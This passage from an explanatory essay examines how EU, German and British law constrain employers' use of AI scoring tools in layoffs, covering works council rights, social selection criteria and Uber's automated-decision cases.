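The EU's rules for high-risk workplace AI systems do not yet protect employees. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An old scoring model could therefore remain exempt for years, though vendors that update their products often will find it harder to use the exemption.

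The Act also fits the simplest and the most general tools badly. A points scale in a spreadsheet is outside its definition of AI if people wrote all the rules, however unfair they are. A general chatbot is AI, but its maker didn't intend it for layoffs. An employer that adopts one for that purpose may take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user and include testing and technical documentation. This should discourage companies from approving such use, but it will do less to stop managers from asking a chatbot privately.

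### Works councils and social criteria in Germany

The rights described so far mostly belong to individuals, who can't easily see how an employer treated everybody else. EU law has long required an employer planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives and tell them in writing which criteria it proposes to use to choose who is dismissed.

Germany goes much further. Employees there can elect a works council, which has legal rights to be informed and consulted and can block measures on some subjects. Before every dismissal, the employer must explain its reasons to the council and give it a chance to respond. A dismissal without this hearing is void. The council has a week to object to an ordinary dismissal. An objection doesn't stop the dismissal, but if it rests on a statutory ground and the employee sues, the employee can usually stay in the job until the case ends.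 The Meta employees asked an American court for much the same protection but didn't get it.

The works council must also consent to any guidelines on whom to select for dismissal. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can demand such guidelines itself. Since 2021 the statute has expressly applied these rights to guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. A works council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. It also has a say over technology that can monitor staff, so it may get to examine a scoring tool years before anyone uses it in a layoff.

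German law restricts the criteria for choosing whom to lay off. In workplaces with more than ten employees, an employer choosing among people in comparable jobs must consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. The aim is to lay off those who need the job least.

Suppose Marta's insurer is German and gives one point for each year of age, one for each year of service and four for each child. Marta is 46, has worked there for 15 years and has two children, so she has 69 points. Her colleague Jonas is 29, has worked there for three years and has no children, so he has 32. Jonas loses his job before Marta does, even if the tool predicts that he will close twice as many claims as she will.

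An opaque performance score isn't a direct factor in this calculation, but an employer could use one to invoke an exception for employees whose knowledge, skills or performance the business particularly needs. If the insurer exempted its 300 highest-scoring handlers, all 40 layoffs would come from the other 100, and the social criteria would only decide which of them lost their jobs. German courts expect an employer to justify its exemptions, and a company that exempted three-quarters of its staff because of a score it couldn't explain would probably lose.

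The score would also be a problem at the hearing, where the employer has to describe its reasons in enough detail for the works council to assess them without investigating for itself. "The model gave a low score" hardly meets that standard. The council could ask what the model measured, and someone on it might know that injury claims take longer.

The German system protects people like Marta partly by putting people like Jonas, who may be better at the job, at greater risk of dismissal. When an employer and a works council agree on how to weigh the social criteria, courts overturn the weighting only for gross errors, so a council that accepts a bad scheme makes that scheme harder for employees to challenge. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council.

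### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. The old Article 22 prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new rules, which took effect in early 2026, generally permit them, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The employer must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

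For a layoff, this means the human review can come after the dismissal and only for those who request it. Employees who don't ask, because they assume the computer was impartial or have already found another job, never get a review. Under the EU rule, the employer breaks the law by automating the decision even if nobody complains.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, the British text explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, had to draw a similar test from guidelines. British employers must also follow a fair redundancy procedure, and employees who have worked long enough can challenge an unfair selection at an employment tribunal. An employer could therefore obey the data protection rules and still lose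 a case for unfair dismissal.

### Employers' objections and workers' use of these rights

Uber argued in Amsterdam that explaining its fraud checks would help drivers evade them and let competitors copy them. The first concern has some force, because a driver who knows that three suspicious detours in a week trigger an alert can stop at two. Staff could also manipulate a layoff score, for example by taking only easy claims once they learn that the tool counts closed ones. But explaining a score to an employee who has already lost their job does less harm, because they can no longer manipulate it. A vendor's fear that rivals will copy its model is also reasonable, and the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case addresses it by letting a judge see the details first.

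The time and expense of human review are a stronger objection for platforms than for employers planning layoffs. A ride-hailing company may need to block a dangerous driver within minutes, at any hour, and waiting for a review could put passengers at risk. Employers plan layoffs over weeks. A manager who spends three hours on each of 40 names needs 120 hours, or about three weeks of work, which is a small expense compared with 40 people's jobs. Companies that operate across Europe have a stronger complaint about inconsistency, since each country can implement the Platform Work Directive differently. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, raise this uncertainty on behalf of employers.

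Whether workers use these rights is hard to measure, but the cases suggest that they seldom do so alone. A union and a non-profit group backed the Amsterdam lawsuits. The €825 million fine followed a complaint that 171 French drivers made through a human rights organisation, and the decision took six years.

Companies can also make the rights hard to use. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly because Uber gave drivers guidance only in English and sent them their data in a form that wasn't easily accessible, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). IAPP's *Netherlands' AP fines ride sharing company 10M euro* (2024) reports that Uber called the problems "low impact" and said the regulator had dismissed most of the drivers' claims.

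Some evidence suggests that mistaken automated dismissals are common enough to make complaining worthwhile. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Texas has no equivalent of Article 22, and the workers described their own cases, so the figures are weak evidence of how often European workers would succeed.

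Employees in Germany must generally challenge a dismissal in court within three weeks of receiving written notice. Under the GDPR, an employer has a month to answer a request for information and can take two more months in complicated cases. An employee who wants to know how the software scored them may therefore have to sue before the answer arrives.
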